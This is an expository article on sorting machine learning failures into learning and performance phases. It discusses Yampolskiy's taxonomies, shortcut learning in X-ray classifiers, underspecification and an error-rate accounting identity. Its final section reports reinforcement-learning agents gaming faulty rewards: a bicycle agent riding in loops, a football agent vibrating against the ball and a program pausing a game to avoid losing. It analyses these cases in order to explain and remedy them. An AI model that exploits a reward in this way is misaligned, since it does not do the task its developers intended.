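# Learning-phase and performance-phase failures in machine learning: the distinction and its limits

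## The two-phase division: its origin, its definitions and a way to account for error

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or rewards rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In the learning phase, developers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model scores well on a set of examples or collects a high reward. In the performance phase, also called deployment or use, people use the trained model on new cases. When the system fails, the model may have learned the wrong thing, or it may have learned well enough and then run into a software defect, a bad setting or a kind of case that nobody prepared it for. The difference matters in practice because these failures have different remedies. A badly trained model usually needs more training or a replacement, while an engineer may be able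 to repair a faulty installation in an afternoon without changing the weights.

An email spam filter illustrates the difference between an intended function and a learned function. Its developers collect a year of messages from one company, ask the staff to label each message as wanted or unwanted, and train a model until its classifications match the labels. The intended function is the relation between messages and classifications that the developers wanted, which is to reject messages the recipient would not want and pass the rest. The learned function is the relation that training produced. The two can agree on nearly every message in the collection and still differ. If most of the spam in the collection offered loans and the company had no dealings with lenders, a model that rejected every message containing the word "loan" would score well. The word would be what researchers call a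 shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. At a mortgage broker's office, the same filter would reject messages from the broker's customers. The filter is identical in both offices, so it is unclear whether to attribute the error to the learning phase or the performance phase.

### Yampolskiy's division

The division in these terms comes from *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke about the spelling software. They distinguished failures of a system's intelligence from the ordinary accidents that software and industrial robots have caused since their early days. They sorted the failures of intelligence into mistakes during the learning phase and the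 performance phase. They wrote that in the learning phase a system can fail to learn what its designers want and "instead learn a different, but correlated function".

The word "correlated" matters because a model that had learned something unrelated to its task would score badly in training, and the developers would throw it away. The troublesome model is the one whose learned function agrees with the intended function on the cases at hand, as the loan rule does. The paper's examples are an image classifier that learned the backgrounds of tank photographs instead of the tanks, an agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its target, a program that paused a game to avoid losing, and a football-playing agent that kept touching the ball to collect credit for possession. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker trace all of these except the tank classifier to badly designed utility functions, rules that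 gave the agent points for only part of what its designers wanted.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give no example of a performance-phase failure. They write only that a system "may succumb to a number of possible causes" and cite three references without naming any of the causes. One reference is Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy. Another is a paper by Pistono and Yampolskiy on how somebody might build a malevolent AI on purpose, which is an odd fit because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of failures leaves out hacking and every other intentional cause.

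The remaining reference, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), studies weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. It does list reasons why any autonomous system might start to perform badly: malfunctions, software bugs, more complex system failures, changing environmental conditions, hacking and human error. Scharre assumed that the system could perform its basic functions under most operating conditions, so his list covers what can happen to a competent machine and is a reasonable guide to the performance phase. One of his everyday examples is an alarm clock that works perfectly, but whose owner oversleeps because somebody set it to p.m. instead of a.m.

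Yampolskiy later narrowed the subject in *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, a magazine version of the argument published by Mind Matters. He repeated the two phases word for word but added that most reported AI failures turn out to have other causes, "such as bugs in code or mistakes in design". Taken strictly, this excludes software bugs, which are near the top of Scharre's list. It also conflicts with the learning-phase examples, because a badly designed utility function is a mistake in design. Yampolskiy most likely wanted to exclude ordinary programming errors that have nothing to do with learning, but he gives no rule for telling them apart from the failures he includes.

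Yampolskiy also did not apply the division to his own collection. The 2016 timeline has sixteen entries, from 1959 to 2016, and none is assigned to a phase. The 1959 entry is the General Problem Solver, a hand-written reasoning program that was never trained, so it could not have failed in the learning phase. Yampolskiy (2018) published the collection in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, and presented it as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. He mentioned the division in passing before listing the incidents, and did not develop it into a method for assigning them to phases.

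### The matrix of 2015 and the lifecycle stages of 2019

The 2016 paper supports the two-phase division by citing a more elaborate taxonomy. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified dangerous systems by when and how they became dangerous. He distinguished two stages, before and after deployment, and four kinds of cause. Three are external to the system, namely deliberate acts, mistakes and the surroundings, and the fourth is the system's modification of itself. He filled the eight resulting cells with a mix of familiar engineering problems and speculation about superhuman machines. The "fitness function" in the table is a score that ranks candidate behaviours during training or search.

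| Kind of cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Malicious software and robot soldiers; sabotage by an insider; deliberately unsafe training data | Hacking, such as a reversed sign in the fitness function; false information or harmful orders |
| By mistake | Bugs in the source code; a badly balanced fitness function; goals at odds with human values | Undetected bugs and misaligned goals; misheard or ambiguous commands; conflicts between orders, or between software and hardware |
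| Environment | A complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A bit of memory flipped by a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect |
| Independently | A self-improving system that comes to pursue goals of its own | Further self-modification above human level; bad conduct learned from bad examples |

Yampolskiy acknowledged that his division was "not so clear-cut" in reality, since problematic properties may enter at both stages. He said that most of the problems would fit several categories and that he had put each one where it was most likely to occur. He also said that the line between before and after deployment was very blurry for self-improving systems.

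A deeper difficulty is that the matrix dates some problems by when they entered the system and others by when they became apparent. The cell for mistakes after deployment includes undetected bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that a deployed system "may still contain", all of which entered before deployment and were noticed later. The same cell includes a misheard command, which happens during use. The matrix also splits bad training data between the two phases. Yampolskiy files it before deployment when somebody supplied it deliberately, but he files the swearing of IBM's Watson, which he also blames on bad data, under independent causes after deployment.

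Three years after the two-phase paper, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, replaced the two stages with six: concept, design, development, testing, operation and decommissioning. The concept stage covers whether anyone should have built the system at all, and decommissioning covers the problems of getting rid of it. They presented the stage as one of several labels for a failure, alongside its consequences, human intention and preventability. The stage matters partly because of cost, and they repeat a common assertion among software engineers that fixing an error costs ten times as much at each stage as at the one before.

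Even with six finer stages, Scott and Yampolskiy did not always assign a failure to just one. For the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, they marked design, development and operation. For Watson's unsafe cancer recommendations they marked testing and operation, and for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, concept or design. None of the six stages is called training, so learned errors fall under other stages, and not always the same one. Scott and Yampolskiy put facial recognition systems that could not see black people under design, although they attributed the failure to a lack of training data and implicit bias. They put a group of biased hiring and sentencing systems under development. A developer would probably have looked for the cause of both in the training data.

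### Causes usually assigned to each phase

Despite these differences the literature supports a fairly settled list. To the learning phase, writers usually assign:

- training data that are scarce, unrepresentative, wrongly marked or sabotaged;
- a shortcut in those data that the model picks up in place of the intended function;
- a proxy objective, which is a measurable score that developers use in training in place of what they want, and which turns out to reward the wrong behaviour;
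- a bug in the training code, or a badly balanced fitness function.

To the performance phase they usually assign:

- defects in the software or hardware that runs the model, down to a single flipped bit;
- wrong settings;
- distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases a model trained on and the cases it meets in use;
- misunderstood commands, operator error and misuse;
- attacks, where the writer counts intentional causes at all.

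Distribution shift is on the list of performance-phase failures because the change happens while the model is in use. But it harms only a model whose learned function was too narrow for the new cases, so one could equally call it a learning-phase failure.

The two-phase division leaves out harm done by a system that works exactly as its designers wanted, because both phases judge failure by the designers' intention. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to this standard because safety engineers call a system safe when it does not harm its surroundings, whether or not it does what its designers intended. Scott and Yampolskiy faced the same problem with Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They concede that the software has exactly its intended effect, but they call it a failure because of its social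 consequences and assign it to the concept stage, which the two-phase division lacks.

### When a defect enters and when it shows

Long before the 2015 matrix, reliability engineers had encountered the same confusion and had a vocabulary for it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and a fault introduced during development can stay undetected until the system is in use.

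The loan rule in the spam filter is a fault from the day training ends. At the first company it is mostly dormant, because hardly anyone there receives legitimate messages about loans. At the broker's office it becomes active, and each customer's message that lands in the junk folder is a failure. The problem belongs to the learning phase if it is dated by the fault, but to the performance phase if it is dated by the failures. Most people encounter a system only when it is in use, so classifying incidents by when the harm occurs would put almost all of them in the performance phase, and the division would separate few cases.

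Definitions of "fault", "failure" and "error" vary. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", and allows that the inability may stem from a deficiency in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. Electropedia defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". A filter that never could handle a broker's mail has lost no ability, so under this wording it has a fault but has had no failure. Khlaaf, following a 2017 software engineering standard, starts with an error, which may be a human action, and treats the fault as its manifestation in the software. Avižienis and colleagues use the opposite order, in which a fault leads to an error. In the sections that follow, a fault is a defect in a system, which may go unnoticed for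 a long time, and a failure is the event in which the system does not do what was required. "Error" has its everyday sense of a wrong output.

Avižienis and colleagues also divided a system's life cycle into two phases, development and use, twelve years before Yampolskiy did. In their scheme, development ends when the system is judged to have passed its acceptance tests. They nevertheless count maintenance as a development process, even though repairs and modifications take place during use. By that rule, a company that trains its model further after release is back in development while its customers are still using the product. But they class wrong settings entered during such maintenance, which they call reconfiguration faults, as operational faults. Whether an update belongs to development or use can therefore depend on whether the engineer changed the system or only its settings. That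 distinction is hard to draw for a modern language model, because its behaviour depends on standing written instructions as well as on its weights.

Attacks also have causes in both phases. Avižienis and colleagues observe that an external fault, such as an intruder's script, usually succeeds only where an internal fault, a vulnerability, already exists. The script is a fault that arises during use, and the vulnerability is typically a software flaw introduced during development.

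In their 2004 account, Avižienis and colleagues call failures potentially "subjective and disputable". This is because they judge service by the function the system should perform, which the written specification may describe badly. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Disputes about failure are common in machine learning, because the nearest thing to a specification is often the training score, which is a proxy for what the designers want.

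### An identity for error rates

Where one can measure error rates, some of this argument can give way to arithmetic. Let R_D(h) be the error rate of a system h on cases from a source D, that is, the share of cases in which its output is wrong by the standard of the intended task. Write P for the training cases and Q for the cases in use. Write f for the trained model, and g for the system as run, which is the model together with the software, hardware, settings and instructions that operate it. Then:

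R_Q(g) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_Q(g) − R_Q(f)]

R_P(f) is the learned error. The first bracket is the shift, the change in the same model's error rate when the cases change. The second is execution, the further change when the actual installation replaces the bare model. The equation is always true because R_P(f) and R_Q(f) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. It is a bookkeeping device for comparing the cases in the later sections, not a published result or a theory of why systems fail.

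Suppose the spam filter's model gets 4% of fresh messages from the original company wrong. The developers then run the same model on their own machines on a sample of the broker's mail, and it gets 13% wrong. At the broker's office, the mail server cuts off the end of long messages before passing them to the model, and the installed filter gets 15% wrong. The learned error is therefore 4%, the shift adds 9 points and execution adds 2. Repairing the server would remove the 2 points, and retraining on the broker's mail might remove much of the 9.

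Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published a close precedent. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to rank image classifiers. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they drew pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures. The drops ran from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 83% accuracy to 72%. To explain the change they wrote the difference between the error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ as a sum:

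L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the error, and D and D′ are the wider populations of pictures behind the two sets. Recht and colleagues call the three parts the adaptivity gap (how much years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the scores), the distribution gap (a real difference between the populations) and the generalization gap (luck in sampling). Luck moves a score on 10,000 pictures by about one point, too little to explain the drops. The other two gaps were harder to separate. Recht and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this for a single model, so they compared many. Later models had had more chance to benefit from tuning, so they should have lost more on the new pictures if tuning were to blame. These models tended to lose less, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came mainly from the distribution gap.

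Their sum has no execution term because they were studying models, not installations. For the spam filter, a shift of 9 points between two different offices is plausible, given that careful researchers found a shift of 11 while trying to change nothing. The parts of such a sum may not be measurable, even when the sum balances exactly.

The identity above has similar limits. It needs three measurements, and public accounts of incidents seldom give more than one. Estimating small terms also requires large samples. With two separate samples of 1,000 messages each, the margin of error on a difference between 13% and 15% is about 3 points, which is more than the difference. Running f and g on the same messages removes much of that noise.

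The split between shift and execution also depends on the order of the subtractions, and taking shift first is a convention. Suppose the developers had first tried the faulty server at the original company, where long messages are rare, and found an error rate of 4.5%. Execution would then account for half a point and shift for 10.5 points, with the same total. Some of the added error occurs only when the faulty server handles the broker's long messages, and the identity assigns that part to whichever change comes last.

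When fifteen messages in a hundred are wrong, the error rates don't show which of those errors were learned, which came from shift and which came from execution. A term can also be zero or negative while faults are present, because a change to the installation may correct some messages while it spoils others. An error rate gives a lost court summons the same weight as a stray advertisement.

The shift can be attributed to either phase. A low learned error does not prove that the model learned the intended function, because a shortcut can be right nearly all the time on cases from P. The extra errors it causes appear only when the cases change, and they are then counted as shift. Someone who blames the learning phase can point out that a filter that had learned which messages people want would have handled the broker's mail as well as the company's. Someone who blames the performance phase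 can answer that the filter worked, with 4% error, until somebody installed it where it did not belong. Both are correct, because the 9-point shift required both the narrow learning and the change of office. There would have been no shift if the model had learned the intended function perfectly or if the cases had stayed the same. Measuring the 9 points more exactly will therefore not divide them between the two phases.

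If anything can settle the matter, it is a prior statement of where the system was supposed to work. Scott and Yampolskiy use the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of failure, which is the inability to perform an expected function "under specified environmental conditions". If the filter's makers sold it for any office, the broker's mail lay within those conditions and the fault is in the training. If they sold it for companies like the first one, the broker made the mistake. Khlaaf recommends that AI developers routinely write such statements. She calls the stated conditions an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. She also notes that general-purpose models have no defined operational design domain, and argues that this has made their risks intractable to evaluate.

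## Image classifiers that learned the wrong cue

The standard example of a learning-phase failure is a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot tanks. A neural network can learn to sort pictures without anyone telling it what to look for. In the usual version of the story, researchers photographed a wood with tanks hidden in it one day and without tanks on another. The network told the two sets apart, even on pictures they had kept out of training, but did no better than chance on a fresh set. Eventually somebody noticed that one day had been sunny and the other cloudy, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather. The tank classifier in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's paper, which learned backgrounds, is a variant of this story.

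### Whether the tank classifier existed

The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned some other feature of the photographs is probably not true. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The pictures were taken from the ground, the air or a satellite, and the cue is the sky, the shadows, the trees or how the film was developed. Nobody cites a first-hand source. The 1992 version comes from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI research, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, thought the study behind a widely reused data set was the origin of the story, but ruled it out because the story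 was already in print by 1992.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He suggested there that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

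Gwern connects this talk with a project of 1962 and 1963, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. The system first reduced each photograph to outlines, which removes overall brightness, so it may have been unable to make the mistake in the story. The connection is Gwern's conjecture, since Fredkin did not name the speaker, and no known document records the failure.

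Similar mistakes do happen. Gwern quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier used those patterns instead of the insects to tell the kinds apart.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A far better documented case involves networks trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana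 images for testing. They scored all the networks on X-rays held back from training.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
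|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital system did worse at the other one, though their lower scores in Indiana could have been due to chance. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled test, much higher than it scored on either hospital's patients alone.

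The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. At those rates, roughly three in four of the pairs in the pooled test consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A network that can identify an X-ray's source can therefore rank most pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues checked this with a model that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

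Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

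Using X-rays from only one hospital would not have removed the problem either. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines stored images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients.

This shows that the hospital cue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana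 score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave a pooled score of 0.849 and an Indiana score of 0.683.

The rise in the pooled score is strong evidence that the networks exploited the hospital cue, because nothing else about the collections was deliberately changed. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error on 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. Labelling was also more liberal at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was marked as present if a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, so labelling may explain some of the difference between hospitals.

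Gwern thinks data-set bias is real but seldom serious in practice, and gives several reasons why a modern network would be unlikely to rely on average brightness. One is that developers usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. Zech and colleagues started from such a network, but it still learned to recognize which hospital an image came from.

### Finding the cues in COVID-19 X-rays

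The same problem returned in a more extreme form during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, and many developers had taken their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. An image's collection therefore predicted its diagnosis perfectly. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where he was studying, Joseph Janizek called this worst-case confounding and explained that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

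According to the Physics World article *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the team designed a network representative of those in dozens of published studies. They made small adjustments to it to reflect chance variation in training, and audited hundreds of models in all. The models did worse on X-rays from new sources, which suggested that they relied on shortcuts but did not show what the shortcuts were.

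DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the models may have learned some real signs of disease. They also frequently highlighted the letters or tokens marking left and right, which differed in style between the positive and negative collections. Other highlights fell on arrows and notes that appeared in only one source of COVID-19 images. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, regions that radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues thought the highlights in these regions probably reflected differences in how patients were positioned in the two collections.

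A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but a person still has to work out why. A highlighted diaphragm is harder to interpret than a highlighted arrow because it could mean several things. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, a later paper on the same task, reports that the team therefore also used generative adversarial networks, models that learn to produce realistic images. Another later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found a similar mixture in X-rays from hospitals in Leeds. Its saliency maps highlighted the lower lungs, where one would expect signs of the disease, along with heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

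There is little evidence that these failures affected patients. Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*, reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research. Alex DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because hospitals had laboratory tests. The pneumonia study only simulated screening. Both studies found the failures by testing models on new images, before the models had much of a performance phase.

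### Why training settles on a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed how a network acquires a shortcut by training a simple one to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position.

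To see why training permits this, write s for the rule that sorts by shape and p for the rule that sorts by position. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an average penalty over the n training pictures:

L(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here h is the rule under trial, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula depends on h only through its answers on the training pictures. Both s and p label all of those pictures correctly, so L(s) = L(p). The usual safeguard, testing on pictures held back at random, does not distinguish the two rules either, because the stars and moons are in the same corners in those pictures. A larger collection would not help if the additional stars were in the same places.

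Both rules earn the same score, so other features of the training process determine which one the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues list the design of the network, the choice of data, the form of the penalty and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Their network had a separate connection for each point in the picture, which makes position easy to learn. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Common training procedures also favour simple functions, and the corner where a star appears is a simpler cue than its outline. The most common penalty for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works.

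D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers who choose by that score alone get an arbitrary one of these models, even when a good one is among them.

This can happen without a neural network, and one of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows according to

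dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. The early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. The two pairs fit the early data equally well. But if one runs the model forward, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

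D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The fifty models performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

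The seed explains why some models failed worse than others on pixelated pictures, but not the average fall of 56 points, which was common to the whole batch. An experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, bears more directly on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of it to judge how similar two sentences are, and all agreed with human judges about equally well. They then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Models with the same training data and nearly the same score therefore relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to quite different degrees.

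In many medical cases, the shortcut earns a better score than the intended function could. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures and distinguish them from underspecification, where the two tie. The pooled pneumonia data are an example. A network that read the lungs and also recognised the hospital would beat one that only read the lungs, and in the artificial collections the home score rose from 0.739 to 0.899 as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia. Developers can resolve a tie by adding a further test and choosing a sound model, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. But if the shortcut scores better, the sound model looks worse in training, so they have to change the data or the score.

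### Which phase the error belongs to

The network that sorted stars from moons is an extreme version of the spam filter in the identity for error rates. Its learned error is about zero, and all 50 points it loses when the shapes move count as shift. This could suggest that it failed in the performance phase.

One could reply, largely correctly, that the defect was already in the learned function and that a better test set would have exposed it before anyone used the model. The pneumonia network did not change between the pooled test and the Indiana test, so its reliance on the hospital cue was a dormant fault that the Indiana X-rays activated. Geirhos and colleagues revealed the same kind of fault in their network just by moving the shapes.

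The reply also exposes a weakness in the accounting, because the size of the shift depends on which cases count as the training cases. The AUC is the share of pairs that a network ranks correctly, so the remainder can be treated as an error rate. The network trained on both hospitals got 6.9% of pairs wrong on the pooled test and 18.5% wrong in Indiana, a shift of 11.6 points. But it got 19.5% wrong among Mount Sinai patients alone. Measured against that figure, the shift is minus one point, and nearly all of the Indiana error was already present at one of the training hospitals. The pooled test hid this error because it included so many pairs that the network could rank correctly by using the hospital cue. If the developers had added the Indiana X-rays to their own test set, some of the error would have counted as learned error instead of shift, without any change in the model.

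However, a better test set is harder to obtain than the reply suggests. It has to contain cases in which the shortcut and the intended function give different results, and a different hospital may not supply them. In the 2020 preprint of their study, DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing on outside data is insufficient, because a shortcut may keep working in new hospitals. Zech and colleagues describe how this could happen with a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube, and a network may learn to look for the tube. It could score well at many hospitals that follow the same practice, but miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet. Someone would have to suspect that the network relies on the tube before they could design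 a test to expose this fault.

The test also works only if people agree on what the network was meant to do. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus made this point when they told the tank story. They wrote that when a network gives an unexpected answer, one could equally well say that it had been using a different definition all along and that the difference had only now become apparent. Geirhos and colleagues similarly concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations. The intended function of the pneumonia network is not in real doubt, since nobody wanted a detector of hospitals, so its fault belongs to the learning phase.

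Informed people disagree about whether one skin cancer classifier learned the wrong cue. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with surgical ink, and a 2019 study found that the ink made a commercial classifier more likely to label a mole malignant. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural failure. They expect the ink to be missing when the classifier is in use, because the classifier would itself be part of making the diagnosis. Gwern answers that the ink records a doctor's concern, which is real information, and that using it is desirable if it improves diagnosis in practice. The ink is legitimate evidence if a doctor will already have marked the mole before the classifier is used; otherwise, the classifier has learned a shortcut. That depends on how the clinic plans to use the classifier, so examining the weights cannot settle it.

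## Agents trained on a reward that paid for the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from examples that people have already labelled, the agent has no labelled answers to learn from. Its policy is the rule it ends up with for what to do in each situation. Developers have to choose the reward, and one that is easy to compute may encourage something other than what they want.

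Yampolskiy and Spellchecker gave this explanation for their three other examples of learning-phase failure: the bicycle that circled its target, the footballer that kept touching the ball and the program that paused a game to avoid losing. With some corrections, the original accounts support it for the bicycle and the footballer. The game program differs because it found the pause through a search it ran after it had finished learning.

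### The bicycle and the footballer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. If the agent had been rewarded only on arrival, it would have had almost nothing to learn from, because it would first have had to reach the target by luck. They therefore used shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they rewarded progress towards the target but set no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

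Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite this post but say the agent circled "around the target", when it was actually circling about a kilometre away. An agent that circled the target would have learned to balance, steer and find the right place, and would have failed only to cover the last few metres, whereas this one had learned to balance but had made no progress towards the target. Randløv and Alstrøm saw the circling during training and went on to produce an agent that reached the target, so they found and removed the fault before anyone relied on the result.

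The football story is less well documented. David Andre and Astro Teller were training a football-playing robot and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. According to the LessWrong post, the source is a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who included the story in a 1999 paper with two colleagues. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker retell it correctly. It is hearsay, but much better hearsay than the tank story, because named people described their own work to a named colleague who then published it.

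The bicycle agent could get more reward by riding in loops than by riding to the target. Suppose it receives 1 for every metre it moves closer to the target and 0 for every metre it moves away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back gives it a reward of 10. If the target is 1,000 metres away, a hundred loops give it as much reward as riding straight there, and it can keep looping for more, whereas the straight ride ends on arrival.

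Whether looping is the best policy under this reward depends on how much later rewards count. Developers usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If each metre ridden is one step and γ is 0.9999, the straight ride is worth about 950 and endless looping about 5,000. If γ is 0.999, the straight ride is worth about 630 and looping about 500, so riding to the target is the better policy even though the reward is faulty. The agent could still end up looping, because a circle is a stable path for a bicycle and a beginner can find one long before it can ride a kilometre in a chosen direction.

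### A reward that cannot pay for going in circles

The paper that tells the football story also contains a general remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a developer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state of the environment a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

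F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the target. Without discounting (γ = 1), riding 10 metres nearer gives a reward of 10 and riding 10 metres back gives −10, so a loop gives a total of 0. The footballer's potential could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 while it does not. Winning the ball would then give a reward of 1, losing it would give −1, and vibrating against it would give nothing.

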